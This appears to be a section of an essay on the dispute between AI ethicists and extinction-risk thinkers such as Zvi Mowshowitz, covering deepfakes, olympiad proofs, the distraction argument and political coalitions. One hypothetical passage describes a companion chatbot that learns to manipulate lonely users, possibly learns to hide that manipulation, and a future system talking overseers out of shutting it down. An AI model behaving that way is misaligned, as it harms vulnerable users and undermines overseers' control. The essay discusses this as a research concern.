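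Mowshowitz also compared AI ethics with medical ethics, using challenge trials as his example. In a challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease to find out quickly whether the vaccine works. Mowshowitz believed that challenge trials for Covid vaccines could have saved a great many people, that volunteers would gladly have taken part, and that ethicists had refused to allow the trials. He thought AI ethicists usually did something similar but less extreme, letting the particular harms they worried about outweigh the good a technology could do and dismissing that good as greed or mere wants.

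One can assess this without guessing at anyone's psychology. Someone who counts only the harms of technologies will reject some that would have left people better off. *Stochastic Parrots*, for instance, is mainly about costs and risks, so a reader deciding whether language models were worth having would also need to know their benefits.

The comparison is weakest on consent, which was central to Mowshowitz's complaint about the trials. The volunteers would have agreed to take the risk, but a man whom the police arrest because of a mistaken face match never did, and he goes to jail while other people profit from the software. An ethicist could approve of challenge trials and still object to putting him at risk for their profit.

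When Labenz remarked that Mowshowitz sounded like a utilitarian, Mowshowitz said he was a virtue ethicist, meaning he thinks mainly in terms of good character. He added that fixed rules are very useful because people know too little to calculate every consequence. So he can't fault the ethicists merely for following rules. He thinks they follow the wrong ones, and he would have to show this for each rule.

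People worried about AI causing extinction also want society to give up some of a technology's benefits to avoid harm. Mowshowitz can reply that extinction is incomparably worse than a biased loan decision and that nobody could recover from it. This is a good reply to anyone who accepts that AI might cause extinction, but Bender doesn't.

### The deepfake forecast

Mowshowitz also disagreed with the ethicists about what would happen in the next few years. He asked whether an AI-generated picture would convince people that their girlfriends had cheated on them, or whether people would vote for Donald Trump after seeing him fight Godzilla. "It's not going to happen," he said. "We're going to be able to deal with it."

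AI played little part in political advertising in the 2024 election, which Mowshowitz and Labenz were discussing. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* (November 2026) cites a Poynter count for the 2026 midterms and says the total was more than 3,000 times that of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $60,000. About 90 percent of the 2026 ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

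Some of the new ads merely used AI in place of stock footage, but others were deepfakes. One showed a Senate candidate in Texas delivering a fabricated monologue, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (Fortune, October 2026). By 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70 percent of which did not disclose it. Mowshowitz's forecast was about how many viewers would believe the deepfakes or change their votes because of them, which these figures do not show.

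His forecast also left out open persuasion. A chatbot that argues well can persuade people without fake pictures, and labels on deepfakes will not protect anyone from it. That danger would grow as chatbots got better at arguing, so it fits his case about stronger AI better than fake pictures do.

Voters also got bad information that wasn't meant to deceive them. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026), NPR reported a test of seven chatbots in which 14 percent of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. This is much closer to what Bender and her co-authors had warned about, fluent text with nobody responsible for its accuracy. Mowshowitz may well have been right that society could cope with fake pictures, but he paid too little attention to ordinary mistakes.

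### Mathematics and the parrot

In 2023 *AI #17* reported that the mathematician Terence Tao expected AI to be good enough to co-author mathematics papers by 2026. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by solving five of the six problems. The problems were new, and the models wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

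These results are hard to reconcile with Bender's prediction that a machine-learning system cannot learn things outside its training data. She could say that the contest problems resemble older ones the models had read, but the models still had to find the right steps for the new ones. The proofs also count against her explanation that language models seem impressive because readers supply the meaning of the text. Olympiad graders check whether each step follows from the ones before, and they do not assume that a vague argument is sound.

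The Olympiad proofs do not refute every part of the parrot argument. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* separates several claims that people make under that name, and notes that some could be true even if others are false. These include the claims that a language model lacks the right kind of internal process for reasoning, that training by gradual adjustment can never produce genuine understanding, and that language requires a social life that models do not have. The proofs are evidence against the claim about reasoning, at least if finding proofs for unfamiliar problems counts as reasoning. They do not show that a model understands a promise or an apology as people do. Mathematics may even be the subject where a system could get furthest by manipulating symbols.

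Whether a system understands hardly matters to Mowshowitz's argument, because he fears what it can achieve. A model that proves things it has not seen proved is doing more than repeating what it has read, so the parrot comparison is a poor reason to dismiss his fear.

The proofs are much weaker evidence about what an AI would try to do. A mathematician gives the system a problem and can check the answer, and a wrong proof kills nobody. This doesn't test whether the system would ever pursue a goal of its own against people's wishes. *AI #37* warns against taking much comfort from tests on current models. If a model turns out to be dangerous, later ones can be at least as dangerous, but a more capable model may be unsafe even when the current one is safe.

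## Whether the two causes compete or can be pursued together

People who disagree about how likely AI is to kill everyone can still each pursue their own work, unless one side uses up resources the other needs. The distraction argument, as Roytburg and Miller (2025) put it in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, is that worry about unlikely but enormous disasters diverts talent, funding and attention from harms that people, especially marginalised people, already suffer. They call the result "deferred justice", because fairness has to wait until somebody has dealt with a speculative danger.

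In 2023, Gebru and her co-authors applied the argument to public debate, complaining that the pause letter steered discussion towards imaginary digital minds. That October, Joy Buolamwini applied it to money and lawmaking, which she said would shift towards hypothetical harms if people called those harms more important. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) records related complaints from ethicists, who say that people worried about existential risk are better organised, recruit more college students and get sympathetic people into influential jobs.

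People worried about existential risk from AI also have wealthy backers. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts the foundation Open Philanthropy's spending on alignment-focused safety research at $336 million. This spending supports the distraction argument only if some of the money would otherwise have gone to work on AI's present harms. Open Philanthropy also funds malaria prevention and farm animal welfare, which seem more likely alternative uses of the money.

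Mowshowitz answered the argument in his 2023 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, saying that the ethicists start the fight when they "choose to think of this as a zero-sum game", since everyone gains when both kinds of work go ahead. He promised to weigh the costs and benefits of any proposal to reduce present harms and to support the good ones. But he also said that such proposals "can't be our focus", and that the ethicists' concerns could distract from extinction risk when people used them to dismiss it. So he agreed that attention is limited and wanted more of it for extinction risk, but he objected to people telling the other side to stop talking.

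Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, explains how warnings about extinction could either hurt or help work on AI bias. If the public has a fixed amount of attention for the consequences of AI, time spent on extinction leaves less for bias. But the warnings could also make people take the whole subject more seriously, and enough of the new attention might go to bias to leave its researchers better off. Which of these happens is an empirical question.

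### Opinion, money and attention

The best evidence is about public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Other groups read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Depending on the experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

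The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause present harms by 0.18 points. In the second, they lowered ratings of how much present harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, the only result that favours the distraction argument. That fall narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing several hypotheses, and the third and largest experiment did not replicate it.

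Mowshowitz wrote about the experiments in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* (2025), his clearest later statement on the distraction argument. He called the result "rather definitive" and said that reading about existential risk seemed clearly to increase concern about present harms. The second claim is too strong, because the increase shrank in the third experiment and was no longer significant after the correction. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

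Ratings are also a poor test of whether the two causes compete, because a participant can give every danger ten out of ten. Legislators have limited time, and a committee that spends a morning on rogue AI can't spend the same morning on software that rejects tenants. Five headlines also can't show what years of news coverage would do.

A commenter under Mowshowitz's post pointed out that the conclusion covers only one direction. Even if talk of extinction doesn't reduce concern about present harms, talk of present harms might still reduce concern about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) give a reason to hope that it doesn't. They report that public concern about AI rises when messages describe nearby harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, while campaigns about extinction have not kept people involved. But people who fear for their jobs may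 never come to worry about extinction.

Money and attention are harder to study, because there is no way to observe 2023 without the warnings. Häggström cites a comparison of several measures before and after that spring, which points to a sizeable gain for AI ethics over the rest of the year. In August 2023, for example, the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. It also gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five. In November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Prominent ethicists gained Twitter followers faster than before, and Google searches for most of them held steady or rose.

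Governments also addressed present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. The British government's AI Safety Summit, held a few days later, better supports the ethicists' case. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects connected with extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms.

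This evidence makes it unlikely that the extinction warnings of 2023 greatly reduced support for AI ethics, but it doesn't rule out a smaller loss. ChatGPT had just increased interest in AI generally, so the ethicists might have gained even more support without those warnings. Grants and follower counts also don't measure how legislators spent their time.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI, came to think he had been wrong about the distraction argument. In remarks Mowshowitz quotes, he separates the effect on individual opinions from the effect on the coalitions that lobby for laws, and says the second worry has not come true either. He thinks the two coalitions have often benefited from each other since Biden's order, even though they generally don't want to work together.

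Mowshowitz praised Narayanan for changing his mind but drew nearly the opposite lesson from the order. He wrote that, if anything, the ethicists' concerns were "poisoning the well" for his. In his view, the Trump administration and many people in Congress had come to hate the word "safety" so much that they would hardly listen to the case about extinction. He supported this claim, which reverses the distraction argument, only with his impression of Washington.

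Later that year he blamed his own side for a similar problem. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he said he had been wrong to welcome the 2023 pause letter, although he had thought it deeply flawed and had not signed it. He said opponents had used it for years as "a club" against anyone who said advanced AI might be dangerous. If he is right, the ethicists are at most part of the reason politicians stopped listening.

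### When one solution serves both causes

In the interview, Mowshowitz said that there was room for both causes and that their solutions are complementary. He said that anything that helps people keep an AI under control will also stop it from spreading misinformation or manipulating its users.

Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot on its users' ratings, and the chatbot learns, without anyone intending it, to flatter lonely people and make them feel guilty about logging off. To fix this, the engineers need to detect the manipulation and train it out without merely teaching the model to hide it. People worried that AI will kill everyone need the same tools for a future system that might talk its overseers out of switching it off. Mowshowitz and an ethicist who wants to protect lonely users should therefore fund the same research.

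Researchers in the two fields already work on many of the same problems. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. Both groups study how to teach a system what people value, how to explain its decisions and how to prevent "jailbreaking", or tricking a model into ignoring its rules. Both also use autoencoders, programs that compress data into a simpler form. Ethicists use them to look for bias in how a model represents people, and safety researchers use them to find out which concepts a model is using.

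Making an AI more obedient doesn't help when the harm comes from what its owner wants. Suppose a government buys a system to track protesters through a city's cameras. The system identifies the right people, never deceives its operators and stops when they tell it to. The engineers have solved the control problem, but every improvement makes things worse for the protesters. Similarly, if a landlord tells a model to reject applicants from certain neighbourhoods, an obedient model will reject them.

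Mowshowitz should find this easy to accept, since he put half the blame for a possible catastrophe on what would happen after engineers had made AIs obey their owners. In his 2025 post, he also argues that people who fear the concentration of power often forget that nobody knows how to make AI do as it is told, and that some measures that reduce one of these dangers can make the other worse. For instance, putting a single authority in charge of the most powerful AI might keep it away from careless developers but would give that authority frightening power.

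He then says that no such conflict exists between "mundane harms" and extinction risk, apart from limited budgets and some short-term fixes that wouldn't work on stronger systems. But surveillance and concentrated power are among the ethicists' main complaints, so if the remedies for concentrated power conflict with those for extinction risk, part of the ethicists' programme does too. His claim is much more convincing about manipulation and misinformation than about power.

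The commenter who had pointed out that the experiments tested only one direction also defended a different version of the claim. They argued that halting the development of more powerful AI would prevent extinction and give people time to deal with everything else, whereas fixing today's problems one by one might only help companies carry on. This is right about harms from future systems, but a halt to new models would leave the old ones running, so it would do little for someone the police have already arrested because of a face-recognition error.

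### Why more money would not end the quarrel

Labenz suggested that governments might end the rivalry by spending heavily on both causes, as American legislators often do when they pass a huge spending bill with something for everyone, and nobody has to care about anyone else's project. Mowshowitz wished it were that simple. If money were the main remedy, he said, everyone could agree to "100 billion here, 100 billion there". But he thought governments would have to impose burdensome restrictions on which models companies could develop and how people could use them. Some restrictions would address his problem and others the ethicists' problem, so the two camps would compete for a limited resource "in a much more clear way".

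That resource is the amount of trouble a government is willing to cause AI companies. Suppose a legislature will pass only one law that costs the industry a billion dollars. It could limit the size of training runs, which wouldn't help a woman whose bank unfairly refuses her a loan, or require audits of lending software, which wouldn't stop a laboratory from building something it can't control. Each camp then has a reason to argue that its own danger is the urgent one. Mowshowitz had accused the ethicists of choosing to see the situation as zero-sum, but the situation he described here is at least partly zero-sum regardless of how anyone chooses to see it.

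Some rules could help with both problems, such as those that make companies liable for damage their models cause or let outsiders inspect models before release. Bristow and colleagues say that both camps support many of the same policy proposals and think technology companies take their responsibilities too lightly. One law that satisfied both camps would also require less patience from a government than two separate laws.

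Mowshowitz still cares about how money is divided between causes. In *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, he says that anyone with a limited budget for reducing harm has to choose. In *AI #161 Part 2*, a 2026 issue of his newsletter, he criticised OpenAI's charitable foundation, which was worth more than $100 billion, for planning to spend less than 1 percent of that in the year. He complained that most of the money it spent was going to "sounds-good generic causes with 'AI' stapled onto them" while the foundation avoided saying that AI might kill everyone. He was criticising the foundation, not AI ethicists, but a researcher on bias could make the same kind of complaint if a large grant went to work on extinction.

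### Who keeps the quarrel going

Mowshowitz thought his side disliked the ethicists partly because it expected them to sideline it. He compared the camps to two towns, one of which dislikes the other because it can see an attack coming. He also blamed the ethicists for taking over the phrase "AI safety" and for describing a danger in current AI and then denying that future AI would pose it. Labenz thought it was "probably really dumb" that the camps were so often at odds, and he blamed both because each called the other's concern a distraction.

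Häggström expected the same symmetry when he began his essay, but he found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from ethicists. He found little from the worried beyond occasional remarks, such as one by Yudkowsky in 2020. Häggström discloses that his work is mostly on the safety side, so he may notice ethicists' rudeness more than his own side's.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh offer some support for his view. They used a language model to judge how each paper treated the other field, and checked a sample of its judgments themselves. Only 32 papers tried to discredit the other field, and about 26 of those were on ethics. Indifference was far more common, as 95.4 percent of all the papers did not engage seriously with the other field. Roytburg and Miller found a similar separation in co-authorship. In their study of 6,442 papers from 2020 to 2025, 83.1 percent of collaborations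 stayed within one camp, and 5 percent of papers supplied more than 85 percent of the links between the two.

People can also be hostile without telling others to be quiet. According to Bristow and colleagues, ethicists complain that people worried about extinction dismiss their concerns as "pet issues", ignore their expertise and gloat about press coverage. Some ethicists damaged their careers by raising problems at companies that now talk about extinction risk. If disrespect counts as hostility too, Labenz's verdict is fairer than Mowshowitz's.

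More fundamentally, Bristow and her co-authors object to the idea of two camps. People who work on AI disagree about whether anyone can measure intelligence, whether companies should publish their models for anyone to use, and whether warnings of extinction help those companies. Their answers don't sort them neatly into two groups. Treating them as two groups makes people easier to stereotype. It also hides the people who share some views with each side, who are the most likely to help the groups understand each other.

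Häggström adds accelerationists as a third camp. He regards ethicists and safety researchers as natural allies, because both want companies to proceed carefully and accelerationists want them to hurry. He admits that other pairings occur. In a public debate in June 2023, the accelerationist Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts as an ethicist, argued together that AI was not an existential risk. Torres instead groups the worried with the accelerationists, expecting the worried to join the race for superintelligence as soon as they think they have solved alignment.

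An ethicist could reasonably say this about Mowshowitz, who wants nearly every other technology to move faster. It is a reason not to trust him as a permanent ally, but a weaker reason to refuse his support for a particular law that restrains AI companies, since the law would restrain them whatever its supporters hope to do later.

### Coalitions in 2025 and 2026

The campaigns of these two years brought together more kinds of people than the 2023 letters had. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. The institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatures. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan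 Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The statement's introduction mentioned economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties as well as extinction.

Mowshowitz signed the statement. He thought its purpose was to create "common knowledge", so that people who opposed a rush to superintelligence would know how many others did too. He valued this more than agreement on a detailed policy, and said he would rather not quarrel with allies over small differences in wording. But his post is about winning over people of different political parties and answering critics who called the statement impractical. It doesn't discuss the ethicists, either as possible partners or as opponents.

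The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 addressed more of the ethicists' concerns. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, lists faith groups, conservative media figures, labour unions and progressive organisations among its supporters. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) objects to a "race to replace" people at work, in relationships and in positions of authority, and warns that this would concentrate power in unaccountable institutions. It also condemns an "influential fringe" that would alter or replace humanity itself. Gebru and Torres had attacked such people for years as heirs of eugenics, and Mowshowitz had attacked some of them as "extinctionists", so the two camps oppose at least some of the same people.

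The ethicists were also building their own coalitions. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, announced one that included campaigners on labour, climate, immigration and children's safety online. In the announcement, the institute focused on AI in schools, hospitals, workplaces and policing, and said the people most affected by these systems should decide how AI develops.

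In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez tried to combine the causes in a bill that would halt the construction of data centres, which supply the computing power for AI. In an announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Ocasio-Cortez complained about government surveillance of Americans, sexual deepfakes and rising electricity bills. She wanted construction to stop until the country had rules for the "existential harm" that AI poses to society. A halt might slow both the training of stronger models and the spread of existing ones, so both camps could gain from it.

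But the bill's possible supporters wanted it for different reasons. As Understanding AI explained in *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, some opponents of the industry fear extinction, while others think such warnings are part of the industry's hype. Many local campaigners object to the water that data centres use, a problem that some of those who fear extinction consider greatly exaggerated. People who stop a data centre in their own town may then lose interest in AI.

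Some of the worried also had doubts about the moratorium. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a post on LessWrong, argued that the world needs a treaty against superintelligence, with international inspectors checking how data centres use their computing power, and that a ban on building data centres in one country would not achieve this. The greater risk, it argued, was that the public would connect the cause with complaints about water and electricity, which would set back the movement for a treaty.
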